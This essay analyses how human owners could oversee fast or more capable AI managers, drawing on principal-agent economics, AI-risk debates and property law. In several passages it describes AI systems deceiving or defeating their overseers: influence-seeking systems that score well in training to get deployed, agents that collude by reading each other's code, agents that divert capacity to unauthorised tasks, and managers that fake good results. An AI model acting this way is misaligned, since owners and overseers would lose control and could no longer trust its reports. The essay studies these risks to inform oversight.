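Let q be the probability of a day without sales when both work, and let ℓ be how many times likelier such a day is when one shirks. The threat just deters shirking if (ℓ − 1)qK = g. But sales sometimes fail to come even when both have worked, so honest partners also suffer undeserved breaks, at an average cost of qK = g/(ℓ − 1) a day. What remains of the value of cooperation is

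v = 2g − g/(ℓ − 1).

The probability of a day without sales is 37 per cent if both partners work and 61 per cent if one shirks, so ℓ is 1.65 and v is about 0.46g. If they can instead change their effort and see the sales every hour, the probability of an hour without sales is 96 per cent if both work and 98 per cent if one shirks, so such an hour is almost no evidence of shirking. ℓ falls to 1.02, and the partners give up on cooperation because they would lose about 47g a day to undeserved breaks, far more than cooperation is worth.

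Releasing the information in batches can solve this problem. Suppose the partners still choose their effort every hour, but the sales record stays sealed for five days and they stop cooperating only if it is blank. A single threat now deters shirking in all 120 hours, so they risk an undeserved break once every five days instead of once an hour. Ignoring interest, v rises to about 1.6g. The record must stay sealed because a partner who saw a sale on Monday would know that no break could follow and could shirk until Friday. The partners must also be patient, because the threatened break has to be as bad as losing about six months of cooperation.

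The result depends on the kind of evidence. If shirking caused accidents instead of preventing sales, an accident in a given hour would be as strong a sign of shirking as one in a given day, and cooperation could survive quick action. The result also depends on a break hurting both partners. If a manager paid its fines to the shareholder, an undeserved fine would only move money between them. If the manager has nothing to forfeit, the shareholder can only dismiss it, which may hurt her as much as it hurts the manager.

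The battery company's owner might therefore discipline the manager better with quarterly accounts than with a live feed of sales. But the manager will usually see the sales before she does. Batching would work better with evidence that the manager can't see, such as an independent survey of customers. The manager's wait also grows with its speed. At s = 1,000, a quarter is 250 machine years, and a threat that distant may not influence the manager at all. The owner can't wait a quarter to stop a loss like Knight's either, so she would need automatic stops that act on live data while she judges the manager on slower evidence.

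### Checking as the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of the whole economy on the shortage of human attention. They compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automation, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. This widens the *measurability gap*, their term for the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify. They argue that as this gap grows, the shortage of human verification limits the economy more than a shortage of intelligence does.

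Suppose an AI decision costs one cent, and checking it takes ten minutes of a person's time, which costs $10. One decision in a thousand contains an error that would cost the company $2,000. Each check would save the company $2 on average, less than the check costs, so the company doesn't check. If the same error would also cost other people $20,000, each check would save everyone combined $22 on average, but the company would still skip it because its own saving would still be $2. Catalini and colleagues expect harm of this kind to build up unseen. They warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output grows rapidly while people get less and less of what they wanted.

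They also expect good checkers to become rarer. People learn to judge work by doing it when they are junior, and firms are automating junior work. Experts are also turning their knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them. Income would shift towards people and firms that can verify results or insure them. The shareholder might buy insurance against bad management instead of supervising it, but the insurer would also struggle to check the work, and she would have to judge whether the insurer could pay a claim.

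The theory fits the fall in human review that He and colleagues measured. Their quality figures stayed flat and show no sign of the hidden harm, but this is also the kind of harm those figures are most likely to miss. The theory is easier to challenge where it ties the cost of verification to human biology, since fast minds could also do the checking. A second copy of the shareholder, also at s = 1,000, could review every decision the first one makes. That might double the cost of management, but it would still be cheap.

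Catalini and colleagues answer that an AI checker tends to share the blind spots of the AI it checks. If two checkers each miss one error in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both miss only one in a hundred. If they miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. The shareholder's two copies would miss nearly all the same errors.

AI checkers may overlap more than human ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports how 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature family journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for pairs of humans and 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI. AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8 per cent of the criticisms that only they raised were correct. Reviewers who make the same criticisms don't necessarily miss the same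 errors, but the figures suggest that three AI checkers are less useful than three independent ones. The shareholder would do better with checkers that differ from the manager and from each other, but she would still need some way to judge the checkers.

### Judging results instead of steps

A principal can often judge a result without reviewing the steps that led to it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, though finding the two factors from 8,051 takes longer. Passengers judge an airline by whether it gets them there, without reading its maintenance logs.

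*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger case. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that 64 instances of Claude, working in parallel under his direction, rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, or roughly three lines a second. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need almost 19 days just to read the original.

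Each change went through two adversarial reviews, but at first none of the new code would compile into a working program. Claude fixed about 1,600 compilation errors in roughly 12 hours. According to Sumner, Anthropic's programming tool has used the new version since 17 June, and "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found evidence of the switch in his copy of the tool. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so an independent assessment of the code would carry more weight. Translation also suits this kind of supervision unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

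Results are a poor guide when they come slowly. If the battery company promises that its batteries will last 20 years, the shareholder may not know for 20 years whether the manager kept that promise. Laboratory tests can speed up ageing somewhat, but a faster manager doesn't make a battery in a customer's house age any faster. By the time the first batteries reach 20 years, the manager will have made over 600 million further decisions. If the promise was wrong, many of those decisions may rest on the same mistake.

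Rare failures are hard to judge for a different reason. Suppose the manager saves money on maintenance and raises the yearly chance of an explosion at the plant from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The chance of ten years without an explosion falls only from 99 to 90 per cent, so a decade without one is little evidence that the maintenance is adequate, while the savings make the manager look good every year. If copies of the same manager ran a thousand such plants, there would be about ten explosions a year instead of one, and the difference would show quickly. Pooling records doesn't help with a disaster that has never happened anywhere, or with one that would strike every plant at once.

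When the harm is irreversible, reviewing results is too late, even if they are prompt and unmistakable. The exchanges could cancel trades after the Flash Crash, but nobody can restore a valley to its original state after the company has mined it. The shareholder would have to review such decisions beforehand and make the manager wait for her answer. She has time for 100 reviews a day, which may be enough if few decisions are irreversible and she can tell in advance which ones are.

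## Whether more capable agents leave their principals worse off

The software copy of the shareholder's mind was faster than she was, but no cleverer. Suppose instead that her manager works at human speed but is far more capable than she is. She has time to read its decisions but can't always tell a good one from a bad one. Such a manager should make the company more money, but how much of it reaches her depends partly on how much the manager can keep for itself.

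### What an agent can keep

*Agency rent* is what an agent gains, beyond the pay needed to hire it, because the principal cannot fully observe or direct it. For a simple example, suppose a human manager runs the battery plant, which brings in $1,000,000 in a good year and $400,000 in a bad one. The chance of a good year is 80 per cent if he works hard and 40 per cent if he coasts. He dislikes working hard as much as he would dislike losing $20,000, and he has no better offer elsewhere. The owner sees the plant's results but cannot see how hard he works.

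If the owner could see his effort, she would pay him $20,000 for it. Since she can't, she has to offer a bonus for good years. Hard work raises his chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20,000/0.4 = $50,000. When he works hard, he collects it in 80 per cent of years, so his pay averages $40,000. The extra $20,000, compared with what she would pay if she could see his effort, is his agency rent. The owner still does well, because hard work brings in an extra $240,000 a year on average.

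The rent arises because she can't make him bear losses. If he had savings, she could charge him $20,000 a year for the job and still offer the bonus. He would have the same reason to work hard, and his rent would be zero. *Providing Certainty* (2026) states this as a general result of the standard model, though it also describes another model in which an agent who can bear losses still keeps a rent. An AI manager that owns nothing resembles the manager without savings.

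In general,

rent = c × p₀/(p₁ − p₀),

where c is the cost of effort, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of an apparently good year with and without it. What greater ability does to the rent depends on the kind of ability.

| Change in the manager | Bonus needed | Agency rent | Owner's gain from hard work, after pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Runs a plant twice the size, with twice the effort | $100,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
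| Hard work succeeds 95% of the time | $36,000 | $15,000 | $295,000 |
| Can coast and still report a good year 70% of the time | $200,000 | $140,000 | $80,000 |

If the manager could coast and still report a good year 75 per cent of the time, the owner would have to pay $320,000 on average to get $240,000 worth of effort. She would do better to pay nothing and let him coast. His rent would then be zero, but she would lose the $200,000 she used to gain. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) calls the gap between what a principal wants and what she gets *agency loss*. It can be large even when the agent gains nothing.

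The principal and the agent can also both gain. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the agent is a company that chooses which AI model to use for a customer's task. In one set of experiments, the most capable and expensive model was worth paying for only if the customer could inspect what the company had done. Inspection could then make the customer better off and raise the company's rent.

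### Christiano's fear and Hanson's reply

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people could lose control of the future without a single AI system suddenly seizing power.

The first involves proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. Trial and error makes AI systems very good at whatever is easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, and less good at what people care about, such as preventing crime. Christiano expects companies to keep making profits, but eventually to make them mostly through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Investors will "own" shares in these companies and sometimes try to use the profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. People can correct bad proxies for a while, but in time this too becomes too complex for them.

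The second involves AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that score well in training, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well because doing so gets it deployed. Developers therefore can't tell from a high score whether a system seeks influence or shares their goals. An influence-seeking system might behave well for years, until a war or a cyberattack sets off failures in many systems at once and people can no longer recover. Christiano finds it very plausible that such systems would emerge by default. But he also argues that developers modify successful systems gradually, so they might get the goals roughly right before any system is sophisticated enough to score well just to gain influence.

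Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) that this fear is about agents and doesn't fit the large literature on them. Researchers have found that many things make agents more troublesome, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, and agents being hard to replace or finding it easy to coordinate, but they have not found that cleverer agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are still modest. Hanson thinks it plausible that losses simply grow with the value of the work, as they do when the plant doubles in size.

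Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a queen, who needs people to manage her wealth. It is far from obvious that she does worse when the candidates are more capable, and he suspects she does better. He says that anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different has the burden of arguing for it.

Christiano answered that the principal in these models is perfectly rational too. The plant's owner knows every probability in the table, so she can work out the right bonus and will never accept a deal that leaves her worse off than having no manager. A twelve-year-old who owned the plant might accept such a deal. Hanson replied that in some models a less rational principal does face a fully rational agent, and the agent doesn't earn huge extra rents.

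Christiano also changed the example so that the king next door gets much cleverer advisers. To keep up with him, the young queen has to leave more and more decisions to her own advisers, including ones she doesn't understand. Each ruler may be right to delegate, given what the other is doing, and both may end up with less control than before. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which this leaves both rulers worse off.

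### Deposed child rulers

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, looked for real children in the queen's position. Richard III, protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that economists find only modest losses because they mostly study agents whom courts and rivals can punish. A regent with an army or a powerful AI system may face no such check.

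One reader objected that a list of deposed child rulers has selection bias, because it leaves out the children whose regents served them well. Advisers have also deposed many adult rulers. If they deposed children no more often, that would be some evidence that a wide gap in ability between ruler and adviser doesn't make betrayal more likely. Armstrong's examples don't settle this, because they include no rates. They show that an agent can take everything from a principal, which the standard models rarely allow for. But they are weak evidence about the effect of cleverness, since a regent usually has soldiers and officials as well as more experience.

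### What the existing models assume

For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched the literature extensively and spoke with several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists more often study principals who are more rational than their agents, such as firms that exploit their customers' mistakes.

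Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an example in which she doesn't. Suppose she pays an agent to reduce carbon dioxide and thinks capturing and storing the gas is the only way to do it. If the agent knows of a chemical reaction that also works but would indirectly kill everyone, her payment could reward it for using that reaction. Garrett thought this conclusion so immediate that economists might see little point in modelling it, and he warned against concluding from the literature that such outcomes can't happen.

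The models generally assume that courts will enforce contracts, and small changes in their assumptions can greatly alter their results. Carlier and Davidson conclude that the existing literature neither supports Christiano's fear nor counts much against it. They originally wrote that AI agents would inevitably earn some rents, but changed this to "could" after a reader pointed out that the agents might earn none.

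Hanson objected that he had never called the literature strong evidence, only said who bore the burden of argument. He added that people can accuse any theory of making false assumptions. That is a fair general defence of economics, but Carlier and Davidson's complaint is more specific. A model that assumes the owner already knows every trick can't show how much a cleverer manager would gain from tricks the owner hasn't thought of.

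Carlier and Davidson are less convincing about enforcement. They argue that people who couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems would quickly notice and stop using those systems. But with an influence-seeking system of the kind Christiano describes, people would notice nothing wrong until it was too late. Carlier and Davidson suggest that military security may offer closer parallels than economics does, since guards have sometimes killed the leaders they were protecting.

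### Richer, with a smaller share

Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents. He said it didn't, because ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich, and they would then compete with people for influence over the future. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

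Suppose people own everything in a world worth 100. AI systems increase its value to 1,000 and keep 600 as rent. People now have 400, so they are four times as rich, but their share has fallen from 100 to 40 per cent. They are better off if we measure wealth, but worse off if we measure influence over the future. The battery shareholder can buy far more of anything that factories make, but AI systems might outbid her for a particular valley.

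This explains some of the disagreement. Hanson was arguing mainly against the claim that people would end up poorer or dead. He said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that he was "baffled" when Christiano denied that this was his point, because he had thought the whole essay was about agency failure. He regarded a change in relative wealth as an old and separate worry. His reading was understandable, since Christiano's essay does mention theft, extortion and wholesale manipulation. Carlier and Davidson also found it unclear from the essay that people would end up richer. Ben Garfinkel, who also studies AI risk, offered them some evidence against an absolute decline, which is that life has kept getting better since the industrial revolution even though people have relied more and more on proxies and pursued them harder.

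People also disagree about how much the share matters. Carlier and Davidson weren't sure why anyone should care about it for its own sake, though they suggested that resources are finite and one party's influence comes at another's expense. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* distinguishes peaceful disempowerment, in which people lose relative influence without a catastrophe, from violent disempowerment, and questions whether preventing disempowerment should be the top priority.

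Hanson and Christiano agree that rents matter. If AI systems earned no rents, their owners would get the wealth they produced, much as slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence. If AI systems do earn rents, the effect on the human share of wealth depends on how much those systems save.

### Incomplete contracts

The human manager earned a rent because he disliked effort. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that developers may be able to build AI agents that don't dislike effort. In that case c is zero, and so is the rent in the formula. But the owner still has a problem if an AI manager works tirelessly towards the wrong goal.

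Nearly all contracts are *incomplete*, meaning that they don't say what should happen in every situation. Hadfield and Koh compare them to the reward that developers use to train an AI agent, which can't cover every situation either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve customers' requests quickly and closes them unresolved. A human employee could do the same, but would probably know that nobody wanted it. People fill gaps in their contracts with shared norms, and developers can't yet rely on AI agents to do so.

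Principals also can't be sure what a trained agent is pursuing. In one experiment that Hadfield and Koh describe, researchers trained a language model to write code with security flaws. Although the training included nothing about marriage, the model began suggesting that a user with marital problems hire an assassin, which the original model had not done.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that incentive pay doesn't work on AI agents, so controlling them depends on human review and limits built into the agent. Carlier and Davidson think the lack of a wage matters less, because an agent that wanted computing power could take its rent in that form. Which view is right depends on whether the agent wants anything it can accumulate, and accumulating would be hard for an agent whose owner switches it off after each task.

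### Asymmetric understanding

In both the pay model and the incomplete contract, the owner could understand what the manager was doing if it told her. Brunnermeier considers the case in which she couldn't. Economists usually study *asymmetric information*, in which one party knows facts that the other lacks but could understand. Two bond traders, for example, may disagree about whether interest rates will rise, but they mean the same thing by a rise. In *asymmetric understanding*, one party lacks the concepts needed to interpret the other.

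He defines someone as *understanding* a phenomenon, for a given question, if no further correct detail about how it works would change her answer. Understanding between two parties is *asymmetric* if one understands how the other will respond, but the other's best picture of the first fails this test and is systematically misleading.

His example is the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game helped it win, but was so strange that professional commentators took it for a mistake. They had all the information they needed, since they could see the whole board and knew the rules, but they misread the move because it didn't fit their ideas about good play. The asymmetry disappeared once they worked out the move's logic.

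Being unable to explain how something works doesn't by itself create the asymmetry. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts in the body, and the explanation didn't change how they used it. Unlike aspirin, an AI manager might adapt to its owner's expectations and produce misleading evidence about itself, so an owner who judged it only by its record would be less safe than the doctors were.

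Brunnermeier argues that this differs in kind from the usual principal-agent problem, in which a manager hides his effort or ability. With an AI manager, the decision rule itself is hidden. Auditing a human manager gives the owner evidence she can interpret, but auditing an AI may not. She can't simply ask the AI for its reasons either, because its explanation comes from the same process she doesn't understand.

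Rauba and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They treat an AI agent's unseen documents, internal calculations and private reasoning as ordinary hidden information, and recommend the usual remedies, such as screening and better monitoring. This seems right for an unseen document, which the owner could read, but is less convincing for a calculation that nobody can put into human terms.

Brunnermeier cites a result by Gabriel Carroll about an owner who doesn't know what her agent can do. If she wants to protect herself against the worst case, the best contract in Carroll's model pays the agent a fixed share of output. Anything the agent does to raise its own pay then raises her income too. But the agent has to want the pay, and she has to be able to measure the output, so this contract too fails if the agent can fake good results.

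People did eventually understand AlphaGo's move, which gives some reason for optimism. But Go has fixed rules, and commentators could study the move for as long as they liked. An AI manager that keeps learning, particularly a fast one, may have changed its methods by the time its owner understands the old ones.

### Whether competition would remove the rents

AI managers are easy to copy, so the owner could have thousands of applicants for one job. In the pay model, however, they can't bid the rent down to zero by asking for less. If a rival offers to run the plant for a bonus of $30,000 instead of $50,000, the owner should refuse, because the rival would take the job and not work hard. Hard work would raise its expected bonus by only $12,000 but cost it $20,000. Applicants could bid the rent away by paying up to $20,000 for the job. An AI manager without property has nothing to pay with,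 but the company that supplies it could pay instead.

Competition can also help the owner choose an agent. Carlier and Davidson cite the argument that a principal could hold an auction and hire the agent with the smallest incentive problem, and so the smallest rent. If she owns two plants that always have the same luck, and one has a good year while the other has a bad one, she knows that the manager of the second plant coasted and can replace it.

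That comparison fails if both managers coast, because their results will match. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents may be able to read each other's code, which would let them cooperate even in a one-time situation where people would be tempted to betray each other. Each manager could then coast only if the other's code showed that it would coast too. Two copies of the same manager might not need to check each other's code.

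Hadfield and Koh cite studies, both in the laboratory and in real markets, in which independent pricing programs learned to coordinate without instructions to do so, keeping prices above the competitive level. This collusion was against customers and the programs' owners profited from it, so the studies don't show that programs would coordinate against their owners.

More advanced systems may not coordinate more easily. Brunnermeier cites a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues in which simple trial-and-error programs coordinated more than large language models, whose behavior was varied and unpredictable. He also notes that human Go players became more varied and creative after they began learning from AI. But many AI traders rely on similar models, which helps them coordinate without communicating.

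A common supplier could cause trouble even if the managers never tried to cooperate. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a company sells agents to competing firms and designs them to keep prices high. The firms' owners might welcome the higher prices, but the same supplier could also design agents that favoured its own products or all reported results in the same flattering way. An owner could not avoid this by interviewing more of the supplier's agents, because they would all be effectively the same.

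Competition between firms may also fail to discipline managers. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models identical firms whose AI agents divide their capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. Each agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task, and each extra unit of capacity adds less to the score than the one before. The agent therefore diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to profit as to the score. Suppose that after diverting b units, the agent values diverting the next one at 100/(10 + b) dollars. It diverts 10 units if a unit of useful work earns $5, and 40 if competition cuts that to $2. In a real market, firms with better-behaved agents might drive the others out, but not if every firm has bought the same agent.

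## What ownership consists of when others do the managing

If the battery company's managers take no rent and the shareholder receives every dividend in full, she has an owner's income. What else she has depends on what ownership includes. Lawyers usually treat ownership as a bundle of rights and duties that can be separated.

The best-known list of what ownership consists of is in Tony Honoré's 1961 essay "Ownership". *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)* (Hodgson, 2012) describes him as internationally known for his work on the subject. Honoré names eleven *incidents*, or features that full ownership normally has, though someone can lack a few and still be an owner. The table applies them to a woman who owns a battery plant outright and leaves AI managers at s = 1,000 to run it.

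| Incident | What it means for the plant's owner | What it demands of her |
|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | She can keep others out | Occasional decisions |
| Right to use | She can use the plant for her own purposes | Decisions at machine pace |
| Right to manage | She decides who uses it and how | Decisions at machine pace, apart from general rules and appointments |
| Right to the income | She receives the profit or rent | Almost nothing |
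| Right to the capital | She can sell it, use it up or destroy it | Occasional decisions |
| Right to security | Nobody may take it without her consent, with few exceptions | Nothing, if others respect it |
| Transmissibility | She can leave it to her heirs | One decision |
| Absence of term | Her ownership has no expiry date | Nothing |
| Duty to prevent harm | She must not let the plant harm others | Decisions at machine pace |
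| Liability to execution | Creditors can take it to cover her debts | Nothing |
| Residuary character | When a lease or other lesser right ends, that right returns to her | Nothing |

Most of the rights and duties that make up ownership still work when the managers are faster than the owner. A slow owner can collect income, write a will and sell the plant once in twenty years. She can't direct the plant's daily use or do much to meet her duty to prevent harm. If the managers release a toxic gas at noon, she may be liable even though she doesn't hear about it until dinner.

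An owner can sell her plant safely only if she is careful about how she does it. If she leaves a standing offer to sell at $100 million and news raises the plant's value to $120 million, a fast buyer will accept before she can withdraw the offer. She would do better to announce the sale a month ahead and let fast buyers bid against each other.

A shareholder has this bundle over her shares but not over the company's plants. In *Macaura v Northern Assurance* (1925), an Irish landowner had sold his timber to a company whose shares all belonged to him or his nominees, and insured the timber in his own name. When it burned, the House of Lords ruled that he couldn't claim on the insurance, because the timber belonged to the company. Company law separated the slow rights from the quick ones long before AI. The shareholder can collect income from her shares, sell them and bequeath them. The company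 has the right to use and manage the plants, and whoever runs the company exercises that right. The shareholder also escapes most of the duty to prevent harm, since she can usually lose no more than she invested.

### The right to decide what nobody foresaw

Economists often define ownership by a single right. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) define an asset's owner as whoever holds its *residual control rights*, meaning the right to decide everything that contracts leave open. A contract can give someone specific rights over the asset, such as the use of a printing press for 5,000 copies of a book, but no contract covers everything. If the book sells out and the contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print one.

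Suppose a second run would be worth $10,000 to the publisher and cost $4,000 to print. If the printer owns the press, he can refuse, so the publisher has to bargain with him. If they split the $6,000 gain equally, each gets $3,000. If the publisher owns the press and can hire anyone to run it for $4,000, she keeps all $6,000. Grossman and Hart assume that both parties see what has happened and can renegotiate at no cost, so the run goes ahead either way. Ownership changes how the gain is divided, and therefore how much each party is willing to invest in the relationship beforehand.

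The owner has to use this right after the unforeseen event and before someone acts on it. For a slow owner, its yearly value is roughly

V = N × v × P(w > T),

where N is the number of unforeseen events, v is what it is worth to decide one of them, w is how long the decision stays open, and T is how long she needs to hear about it and answer. Suppose there are 1,000 events a year, each worth $3,000 to decide, and she needs a day. If every decision stays open for more than a day, her right is worth $3 million a year. If only five do, it is worth $15,000. If every event is over before she hears of it, the right to decide is worth nothing to her, and the managers have it in practice.

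This probably understates her position, because the decisions that stay open longest may also be the largest. The company can't build a plant in an afternoon, however fast its managers think, and a lithium deposit will still be there next week. Her right to make such decisions could remain valuable, provided someone tells her about them and the managers' earlier choices haven't already settled them.

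Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrow the definition further, to a single right, that of excluding others from the asset. In their example, a yacht has a chef, a skipper and only one possible customer, a tycoon. For $100, the chef can learn a cuisine that the tycoon values at $240, but the skill is useless anywhere else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to split the $240 three ways. His $80 share is less than the $100 he would spend, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns it, he and the chef can replace the skipper and split the $240 between themselves, so the chef expects $120 and does learn.

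A tycoon who owns a yacht doesn't have to watch his chef or understand the recipes. The chef serves him because the chef will need access to the yacht later, and the tycoon controls that access. For an owner who thinks more slowly than his managers, the right to exclude others is therefore more useful than the right to decide each new question. A person who owned the computers her AI managers run on could lock them out of the one asset they need to think.

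The threat of exclusion works on the yacht because the chef wants money and there is no other yacht nearby. It might not work on an AI manager. The manager might not mind being shut down, or it might be able to move to another company's computers and lose very little. Someone also has to carry out the threat, and if AI systems run the data centre, its owner may need the managers' colleagues to help switch the managers off.

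The theory also offers little support for the idea that human owners ought to have control. Under it, ownership is most efficient when it goes to people whose effort matters most or whom the business can't do without. The tycoon qualifies by being the only customer. In an economy where AI systems do the work and companies sell mostly to each other, human shareholders might not qualify at all, and output might rise if the managers owned the assets. The shareholders could still keep the assets by demanding a price that managers without property couldn't pay.

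Hart and Moore distinguish control of an asset from the right to its profits, which an investor can acquire by contract without controlling anything. The battery shareholder's claim is mostly a right to profits.

### Legal and economic ownership

Even a right to profits may be worth less than it appears on paper. *The property rights model* (Barzel, 2012) distinguishes *legal rights*, which the state assigns, from *economic rights*, which are a person's expected ability to consume a good or exchange it. People want economic rights, and legal rights are a means of getting them. Someone whose bicycle is likely to be stolen has a weaker economic right to it than a neighbour who keeps hers in a locked garage, although their legal rights are identical.

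Suppose the company makes $1 billion in profit, so her one per cent share is $10 million. If the managers spend a fifth of the profits on their own aims, $8 million remains for her. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the dividend never arrives, her economic right is worth $7.2 million this year, although her legal right hasn't changed.

According to *Economic Property Rights*, legal rights are neither necessary nor sufficient for economic ones. Squatters can live on land without a deed, and a thief can enjoy a stolen car. The *residual*, what is left after costs, belongs in the economic sense to whoever can control it. The chapter cites an argument by the economists Armen Alchian and Reuben Kessel that university administrators are likely to have plusher carpets than managers of profit-making firms, because the administrators can't take the surplus home and so spend it at the office.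 AI managers who couldn't legally own anything could similarly spend the company's money on computers, research or copies of themselves, which would make them part-owners in the economic sense.

Cole and Grossman, in *The Meaning of Property Rights*, warn that some economists' definitions of property rights differ so much from the legal ones that they cause confusion and could lead to bad policy. In law, a thief doesn't own what he stole, so the victim can sue to get it back. Calling the managers part-owners would likewise hide the shareholder's claim to recover money they took. But her claim has economic value only if a court could work out what the managers had done and make them stop.

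*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models a case in which income is divided the same way whether or not humans own the machines. Humans and machines both work, and production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. In the outcome that supports the most humans, machines earn just enough to maintain themselves, and humans receive what their own labour adds plus all the rent from the land. Korinek points out that this could describe a world where humans own everything, including the machines, or one where the machines are "emancipated but broke".

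He also suggests that large technology companies may be early examples of artificial agents, since they use growing resources to maintain and improve themselves while their shareholders have very little control. He doesn't measure how much of this spending the shareholders would have refused, and some of it has presumably made them richer.

### Whether passive ownership can look after itself

Shareholders had little control long before there were large technology companies. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They concluded that management controlled 44 per cent of these companies, which held 58 per cent of the group's wealth, because no owner had enough shares to control them. Management chose the board candidates, and scattered shareholders signed the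 proxy forms that elected them.

Berle and Means thought this had split property in two. Managers had the active part, power over the plants, and shareholders had the passive part, a set of expectations. In return, shareholders got something they could sell at any moment and, unlike a horse, never had to look after.

The record in the decades since then is the best evidence that people can prosper as owners without managing anything. Americans who bought a broad range of shares and left them alone earned returns far above inflation. When the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland reexamined the 1930s data half a century later, they found no clear sign that companies controlled by managers were less profitable than those controlled by owners. Most shareholders today could not run the companies they own, and would probably make less money if they tried.

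But other people were watching those managers. Directors could dismiss them, and courts could make them repay what they took. If bad management depressed the share price, a rival could buy the company and replace the managers. Investors who didn't read the accounts benefited from the scrutiny of those who did. All these people worked at about the same speed as the managers.

A takeover bid in the United States must normally stay open for at least 20 business days, which is about 77 machine years at s = 1,000. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, Delaware's Court of Chancery expedited the case and set the trial for October. A three-month wait would give the managers of the battery company 250 machine years to move assets, rewrite records or continue the conduct that led to the lawsuit.

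Faster institutions might solve this. AI investors could read all company accounts as they appeared and launch a takeover bid within minutes, and AI judges could hear a dispute within an hour or so. A passive human owner could then benefit from their vigilance as she now does from that of other investors. But she would be relying on AI systems to discipline AI systems, and the bidder's own managers would need discipline too. The success of passive ownership shows that most owners don't have to supervise, but someone may still have to.

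### Four passive owners

Human owners in the scenario might resemble several kinds of people who already own things that others manage.

An index-fund holder has a stake in hundreds of companies and probably couldn't name most of them. The fund's manager usually votes the shares, but the holder can sell on any working day, at a price set by people who study the companies more closely than she does. The battery shareholder's formal position is most like hers. Their positions are also alike in practice if AI investors compete to price shares honestly and if selling lets the battery shareholder escape bad managers. Selling won't do that if every company uses similar managers.

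A trust beneficiary has less control. The trustee holds legal title and makes the decisions, but must act in the beneficiary's interest. She can sue if he doesn't, though she generally can't give him orders. In English law, under the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the trust property can end the trust and take the property.

Dividing ownership in this way can also destroy part of it. Grey's *The Disintegration of Property* gives the example of a landowner who can legally leave his land idle even though developing it would pay well. Once he puts it in trust for someone else, neither he, the trustee nor the beneficiary has that power. Managers with a strict duty to maximise returns would be in the trustee's position. If the shareholders wanted to leave a valley undeveloped and accept lower dividends, there might be nobody with the authority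 to agree. The founder of a trust can avoid this by reserving the power in its terms, but has to think of it beforehand.

A landlord who lives abroad leaves her farm's tenant to decide what to plant, but the lease forbids certain uses, and she gets the land back when the lease ends. She can send a surveyor to check the soil, which changes slowly however quickly the tenant thinks. People who leased land to AI companies would be in a similar and fairly strong position, but those who leased out computers would do worse, because the computers would be nearly worthless when they were returned after ten years.

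A ward owns property but has lost control of it. From 2008 to 2021, a California court kept the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship, a form of guardianship in which her father and others controlled her money and much of her private life. She kept recording albums and giving concerts for most of that time. The money was legally hers, but she couldn't decide how to spend it, and the arrangement ended only when a judge terminated it.

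The human owner in the scenario most resembles the trust beneficiary, assuming that the managers have a duty to serve her, that a court can understand and correct them in time, and that she can still take her property back. A beneficiary can reject a bad trustee's explanation even if she couldn't do his job. If AI systems also decide which offers the owner may accept, and she can neither leave nor find independent advice, she becomes more like a ward. This could happen without the law declaring her incapable, because she could sign every document herself while making only the decisions that the managers had prepared for her.

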